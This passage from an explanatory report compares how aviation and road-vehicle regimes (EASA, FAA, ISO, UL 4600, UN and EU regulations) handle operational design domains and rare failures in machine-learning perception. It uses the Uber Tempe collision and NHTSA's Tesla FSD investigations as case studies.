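where ε is the largest tolerable difference and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee is wrong. One classical result, which EASA quotes, is

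G < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Suppose d is 1 million, n is 10 million and δ is 0.05. The formula then guarantees only that the two error rates differ by less than 55 percentage points. To reduce that limit to one percentage point, the company would need about 124 billion training images.

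EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often useless for large neural networks. Until better ones are available, it points applicants to bounds they can calculate from a large, separate test set. With 10,000 independent test images, for example, Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. This guarantee is practical, but it covers only the average over all images, which can hide failures on rare combinations.

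In another objective, EASA addresses known weaknesses more directly by asking the applicant to analyse errors on the training data and "identify and mitigate systematic errors". If the detector repeatedly misses pale runways in its training images, the applicant has to mitigate the error, whatever it calls the pattern.

Errors on the test data go back into the safety assessment. Correcting them can be expensive. EASA warns that changing the data or the training after a test may invalidate the test set, and the company might then have to collect a new one. A team that discovers the problem with pale runways this late therefore has a reason to call it rare and leave the model unchanged.

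### Monitoring the boundary

Three objectives in the concept paper concern monitoring in operation:

- EXP-05 covers the inputs, which must stay within the ODD in both range and distribution.
- EXP-06 covers the outputs, which must stay within the specified performance limits.
- EXP-07 covers the model's confidence, which must stay at the specified level.

A related objective, EXP-04, requires the system to provide an indication of confidence in the first place.

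The company can check a range on a single approach, but it needs many approaches to check a distribution. Suppose it expects a low sun on 2% of approaches, and an airline starts flying to the airport where the share is 20%. The company could investigate whenever at least 3 approaches in a batch of 20 have a low sun. This rule would detect the change in the first batch about 79% of the time. Where the share is still 2%, it would raise a false alarm in fewer than 1% of batches. The company can use such a check to learn that its risk estimate is out of date, but the check does not help the crew on the first evening approach.

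Image B, which shows low sun over a wet runway, would pass the range check, so only the output or confidence monitor could warn the crew. EXP-05 to EXP-07 concern detection, so the company still has to decide in its safety assessment whether the detector should switch off, warn the crew or use another source of information.

The system must also provide a way to record its behaviour. EASA distinguishes three uses of these records. Airlines use them to manage the safety of their flights, manufacturers to check their original assumptions, and investigators to reconstruct accidents. For the first two uses, the data must show the nature and time of each deviation from the expected behaviour and, where applicable, its severity, and must let engineers follow trends over longer periods. A complete record would include missed detections that the company had dismissed as corner cases before release.

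### What is still in draft

EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, in which a program reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also adds Level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human user may be somewhere else or absent altogether. The runway detector assists a crew, so it would remain at Level 1.

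*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an online essay about the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, identifies several changes that could affect a safety case. One is that EASA now describes the OD and ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a line of code, but they can show that it occurred under declared conditions. This makes a missing ODD parameter more serious, because the declaration replaces some of the evidence that ordinary software would need.

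The essay also describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs during real flights to collect data. The invented trial of 6,400 approaches with the detector running in the background was an example. Another proposal would lower the required assurance level by one step if a system demonstrably made flying safer overall, though EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failure conditions. A developer could then argue that the benefit on ordinary approaches compensates for a weakness on unusual ones, an argument that conventional certification does not allow for.

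EASA is turning the guidance into rules in two steps. The first, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, was published on 10 November 2025 and contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it covers systems at Levels 1 and 2 that use supervised or unsupervised learning. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses. The second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026 and Ryan described as still to come, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

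EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, name Issue 02 as its basis, so an applicant has good reason to follow it even though a newer draft exists.

The industry standard that is supposed to supply much of the detail is late. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International, founded in 2019, is writing it as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its AI working group, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee does not expect to publish a collection of use cases and other supporting information until June 2027.

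The title of ED-324 has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the document a "process standard" for development and certification approval, whereas the current title refers to "considerations" for development and assurance. The title is only weak evidence of how strict the content will be.

The delay directly affects the ODD, because EASA says the definition of its parameters "should be the outcome of relevant industry standards". The best public indication of what ED-324 will contain is the scheme that Fateh Kaakai, now co-chair of the committee, and colleagues wrote for it. They contrast their approach, which starts from the data a system may encounter, with the scenario-based ODDs common for road vehicles. If the final text keeps their scheme, its definition of a corner case could still differ from EASA's.

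### The FAA's position

The FAA has no equivalent set of detailed objectives for machine learning. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan rather than a rule. It favours working within the existing aviation system, introducing AI step by step, and treating models fixed before release separately from those that continue to learn.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published in June 2026, is the final report of an FAA research project and covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It evaluates current verification and validation methods and describes uncertainty about how to use AI in aircraft and certify it with confidence. The report is research and sets no requirements for applicants.

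An American applicant must therefore satisfy the general aircraft rules and agree with the FAA on suitable evidence for the project. The applicant could submit much the same ODD and test results to both authorities, but the FAA may not accept EASA's objectives as sufficient.

### Voluntary standards for road vehicles

Car manufacturers have more published standards to choose from. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under this standard, the developer defines the operational design domain, looks for triggering conditions and shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer must keep its list of known weaknesses open after release and evaluate any new triggering condition in the same way as one found earlier.

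UL 4600 is organised around the safety case. Its users have to argue that the vehicle is acceptably safe in its ODD and address what happens if the vehicle leaves it. They also have to define safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in the case remain true. For example, a company that claimed at most 2 misses in 100 low-sun approaches would count such misses in service and revise the case if there were too many. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment but prescribes no general miss rate.

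ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, supplements the older road-vehicle standards to cover AI. BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* gives its scope, which includes safety-related properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a safety claim. The scope excludes the development of AI elements outside the vehicle, even those that detect objects for it, but their developers may consult ISO/PAS 8800 where they have no guidance of their own.

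All three documents are voluntary unless a law, an authority or a contract makes them compulsory. They mostly specify what a company should analyse and argue. The company chooses the ODD and proposes the level of acceptable risk.

### Binding rules for automated driving

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads while the driver remains available. The regulation sets the outer limits on their operation, including a maximum speed of 130 km/h since an amendment took effect in 2023, and the manufacturer adds its own. The system must prompt the driver to take over when it approaches a limit it can detect in advance. If the driver does not respond, the system must stop the car.

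The regulation also requires the manufacturer to have a strategy for detecting and compensating for weather and other conditions that shorten the range of the sensors. The strategy might be to slow the car or prevent the system from starting. The approval authority assesses the strategy, so the manufacturer cannot just declare that fog shortens the camera's range.

European Union Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles. The manufacturer defines the ODD in measurable terms, including conditions such as rain, fog and light. The vehicle must recognise these conditions, anticipate leaving the ODD and bring itself to a safe state when it reaches the boundary. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual and report safety-relevant occurrences in service.

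The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible criterion for bringing such a system to market. To demonstrate that rate directly with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death. In practice, manufacturers have to combine tests, simulations and arguments.

In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to present a safety case, so arguments like those in UL 4600 would become part of type approval in countries that apply the regulation.

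Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The government began collecting evidence for the statement in June 2025 and planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, companies can commit a criminal offence by withholding safety-relevant information from the authorities or giving them false information. Omitting a known failure pattern from a safety case because it seemed too unusual to mention could therefore be legally risky.

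### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who sets the ODD | What the developer must show inside it | At and beyond the boundary | Known weaknesses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General aircraft rules of EASA and the FAA | The manufacturer proposes limits and the authority approves them | The equipment works as intended in the aircraft's operating conditions | Crews obey the limits | Flight manual; reports of unsafe conditions | Binding |
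| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | The applicant, with expert review | Suitable data, stability and robustness | Monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence | Safety assessment; records from service | Guidance |
| ISO 21448, with ISO/PAS 8800 for AI | The developer | The remaining risk is acceptable | The hazard analysis extends beyond the ODD | Evaluation before and after release | Voluntary |
| UL 4600 | The developer | A safety case that passes independent assessment | The safety case covers departures from the ODD | Safety case; performance indicators | Voluntary |
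| UN Regulation 157 | The regulation, with further limits from the manufacturer | No collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable | The driver takes over or the car stops | Documents for the approval authority | Binding where countries apply it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer | Safe driving in ordinary and reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios | The vehicle reaches a safe state | Operating manual; reports from service | Binding |
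| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The authorisation specifies where and when the vehicle may drive itself | Safety as good as that of careful and competent drivers | A person takes over, or the vehicle deals with the situation itself | Penalties for false or withheld information | Binding, with details still to follow |

Developers have at least some influence over the operational design domain (ODD) in every regime. The binding road rules are more specific than EASA's guidance about what the vehicle must do at the ODD boundary, but less specific about the data and the model. No regime excuses a failure just because the developer calls it a corner case.

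### "Reasonably foreseeable" failures

The binding road rules use different wording to limit the developer's responsibility. Under UN Regulation 157, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the EU regulation refers to reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios. A developer could argue that a sufficiently unusual combination of conditions was not reasonably foreseeable.

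The UN regulation gives guidance on what "preventable" means in three traffic situations, such as another car cutting in. It compares the system with a model of a competent and careful driver who starts to brake 0.75 seconds after perceiving the danger and reaches a maximum deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². If two cars are approaching each other at a relative speed v, the driver needs a distance of roughly

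v · 0.75 + v² / (2 · 7.6)

ignoring the time it takes for the brakes to reach full force. At 10 m/s, this is about 14 m. If the gap is only 10 m when the driver perceives the danger, the driver model cannot avoid the collision, so the system does not have to avoid it either.

This calculation assumes that the driver sees the other car. It does not cover how well a careful driver sees in glare, so it cannot show whether a camera's failure in low sun was preventable. A careful driver dazzled by the sun would probably slow down, and a manufacturer would find it hard to defend a system that did not.

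No comparable formula defines "foreseeable," but rare conditions can be easy to foresee. Most drivers know, for example, that the sun can be low while the road is wet. Once a developer has found that its camera fails in these conditions, it can hardly claim that the next such failure was unforeseeable. Developers can use that defense mainly for failures that nobody has found and that a competent search would not have revealed.

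In similar language, the AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect its expected accuracy. This requirement does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, but lawmakers must take it into account when they write new rules for each sector. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step towards doing so. If the final rules keep this wording, a company would have to tell users about every known circumstance that affects accuracy, including combinations it considers corner cases.

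A developer might reply that instructions become useless if they include every rare combination. Fleet size is one way to judge which combinations matter. In the earlier example, a low sun and a wet runway coincide on 4 approaches in 10,000. One crew might not encounter this for years, but a fleet of 100 aircraft that each make 1,000 approaches a year will encounter it about 40 times a year.

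## Accidents and service data that contradicted the safety argument

Accidents and near misses in service test developers' assumptions about a system's inputs. The 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, and a continuing investigation of Tesla's driving software involve ordinary inputs: a person crossing a street, sun glare, fog and dust.

### The Tempe collision

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists the conditions under which Uber allowed testing. The car had to stay on mapped routes, off highways, at no more than 45 mph, and out of heavy rain and snow. Uber did not restrict testing to daylight. The car was travelling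 at about 45 mph on a dry, lit street on a mapped route, so it was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
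| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, so a collision is imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class. It normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a lane the goal of following that lane, but it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It therefore tracked the woman for more than five seconds without detecting that she was walking across the road.

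Even a correct classification might not have been enough. The software gave a goal only to pedestrians near a crosswalk, and the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB's earlier factual report, *Vehicle Automation Report*. The software could still predict a crossing from a person's observed speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. The car could therefore have coped with many jaywalkers, which may have made the omission harder to notice in trials.

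When the software detected the emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would have helped little. The software could increase its deceleration by only 5 m/s² per second, and a rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 35 mph even if braking had begun 1.2 seconds before impact. The same calculation gives about 23 mph with the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later. The software needed a correct prediction earlier to avoid the collision.

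### Was the pedestrian a corner case?

Uber could have argued that the pedestrian was a corner case. She was pushing a bicycle at night, away from a crosswalk, on a stretch of road where no pedestrian had been reported injured in ten years. This combination is unusual, and the bicycle may help explain why the system kept changing its classification of her.

People crossing away from crosswalks were not unusual, but Uber's software designers had left them out. Uber did train its operators for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers "routinely", although the analysis in the NTSB report uses the word "occasionally". The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations.

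None of the definitions of a corner case would have been a reliable guide here. A search for extreme values would have found the speed, which was close to the 45 mph limit, but missed the pedestrian. A search for rare values might have found the bicycle, but not the missing goal or the discarded positions, which could affect much more common situations.

The crash records would not have helped much either. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents with Uber's test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian. To find the weakness before the collision, Uber would have had to examine ordinary encounters with jaywalkers and check the path its software had predicted for each.

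### The assumption about the operator

Uber had no formal safety plan at the time, but its design relied on an implicit safety argument that an attentive operator would take over when the software could not cope. In Tempe, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the collision, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start a response that prevented the collision.

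Uber had evidence against its assumption. It identified 18 operators who had broken its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the videos from inside the cars. It also reduced the crew of each car from two people to one in the autumn of 2017. Adding jaywalkers to a list of known inputs would not have fixed this part of the argument.

After the collision, Uber changed the software, the safeguards and the ODD. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, and braked without the one-second delay even if it could only soften the impact. Uber also kept the car's factory-fitted emergency braking on during tests, which it had not done before. When tests resumed in December 2018, each car had two operators and drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than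 25 mph.

Uber also simulated the collision with the new software. The simulated car classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked early enough to avoid her. This is good evidence that the changes address this event, but little evidence of how the software would handle other pedestrians, because the developers had already studied this collision in detail. Uber's report that the changes caused no additional false alarms applies only to speeds up to 25 mph.

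### Tesla's software in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. It uses only cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to move away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to detect when the camera images are no longer good enough.

In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

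On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, including the fatal one, and lists six more incidents to examine. In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the software did not detect "common roadway conditions" that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

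The alleged defect also changed, from a failure in 2024 to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility, to a failure by 2026 to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Poor camera performance in fog can be acceptable in a supervised system if the system warns the driver in time, so the regulator is now concentrating on the monitor and the handover to the driver.

Tesla told the regulator that an update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. Tesla made stronger claims in public. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, reports that Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the degradation caused by glare. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter NHTSA sent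 to Tesla on 2 July, quotes a post by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In the letter, NHTSA asks Tesla whether this and 14 other public examples are accurate.

Much of the letter requests performance limits. Tesla must state how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, which conditions make it hand over to the driver, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all. The regulator also asks about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public. If they describe failures in glare or fog and predate the crashes, Tesla had anticipated those performance limits.

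Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. By early December there was no public sign of a reply, a recall or a decision to close the case, so the defect remains an allegation.

### Who chooses the operating conditions

The driver of a supervised system decides when to switch it on. In the first letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA suspected that drivers might not know they were "responsible for selection of the operational design domain". It described glare, fog and dust as "relatively common".

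A driver can take on that responsibility only if the limits are measurable or the car gives a timely warning. The July letter also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

### What the crash counts leave out

To calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes, investigators would need to know how far the cars had driven with FSD in glare, fog or dust. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility.

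The count also depends on the definition. In 2024 a crash qualified if FSD had been active at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and in 2026 the window was 15 seconds. A crash that happened 20 seconds after the driver took over would therefore count only under the old definition. But the new definition explicitly includes reduced visibility that someone identified only after the crash, which matters because a car that fails to detect fog may not record it.

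Tesla acknowledged that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) also opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla. Tesla attributed the delays to a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed.

### Red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), into about 2.9 million Teslas over traffic violations such as driving through red lights, which are a common input. Xinhua's report on the opening, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), gives a total of 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, cars using FSD reportedly entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

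Some owners complained that the software had not recognised the traffic light correctly, which would be a perception failure. A car can also recognise a red light and then plan its movement badly, and the public record does not show how often each happened. To tell the two apart, engineers need a log of what the software detected as well as what the car did.

### Rare inputs and common inputs that the design left out

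A rare failure can come from a common input. Suppose airlines make 100,000 approaches with the hypothetical runway detector, and two weaknesses each cause 100 misses.

| | Rare input | Common input that the design left out |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Sun reflected into the lens by a very wet runway | Pale runway among pale fields |
| Approaches with this input | 200 | 10,000 |
| Misses | 100 | 100 |
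| Miss rate with this input | 50% | 1% |

The two weaknesses look equally important and equally rare unless the company counts the approaches on which the detector worked as well as the misses. The company could exclude the wet-runway reflection from the ODD and lose the use of the detector on 0.2% of approaches. Excluding pale runways would raise that to 10%, so the company would probably have to improve the detector instead.

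Jaywalkers in Tempe, like pale runways, are common inputs that a perception system can fail to handle. Glare, fog and dust are also common, according to the regulator's description. A developer who calls such a failure rare may be right about how often the system fails but wrong to treat the input as rare.

### When an unforeseen input becomes a known one

A single confirmed event shows that a failure pattern exists but provides too little data to estimate its rate precisely. If the detector loses a pale runway once in 20,000 approaches, the estimated rate is 5 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 28 in 100,000, assuming such events are independent. The company should record the pattern at once and then search its stored images for other pale runways, including those the detector found.

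The developer usually decides first whether an event was a one-off, because it holds the data. It also has an interest in concluding that it was, so people outside the development team should review the decision. After the Tempe collision, Uber moved operational safety and training into a department independent of development and testing.

Outsiders can reopen the question of whether a system is safe, but their powers differ. The NTSB can only recommend changes, whereas Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state eight days after the collision. NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can investigate and may demand a recall. Members of the public can petition it, as one did in September 2026 with three video links. NHTSA responded by opening a review, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), of the allegation that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools.

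Software updates complicate the decision because a manufacturer can change a car's behaviour remotely without declaring a defect. In the July letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla whether it intends to file a safety recall for each relevant update and, if not, why.

Once the pattern is known, the company has to compare the event with the ODD that applied on that day. If the input was inside that ODD, the event counts against the performance claim, even if the company later narrows the ODD. If it was outside, the company has to find out why the system was running there, and whether the system now operates in a wider range of conditions than the ODD specifies. Either way, the company must choose one of the four treatments and revise every claim that relied on the old assumption, including claims about the people who supervise the system.

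The old weakness also remains in every vehicle that has not received the update. Tesla began work on its new monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from November 2023. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. A safety case should therefore give its figures by software version. If 60 of 100 aircraft have a new runway detector that misses 2% of low-sun approaches, and the other 40 still miss 7.5%, the average for an evenly used fleet is 4.2%, but crews in the older aircraft need the 7.5% figure.
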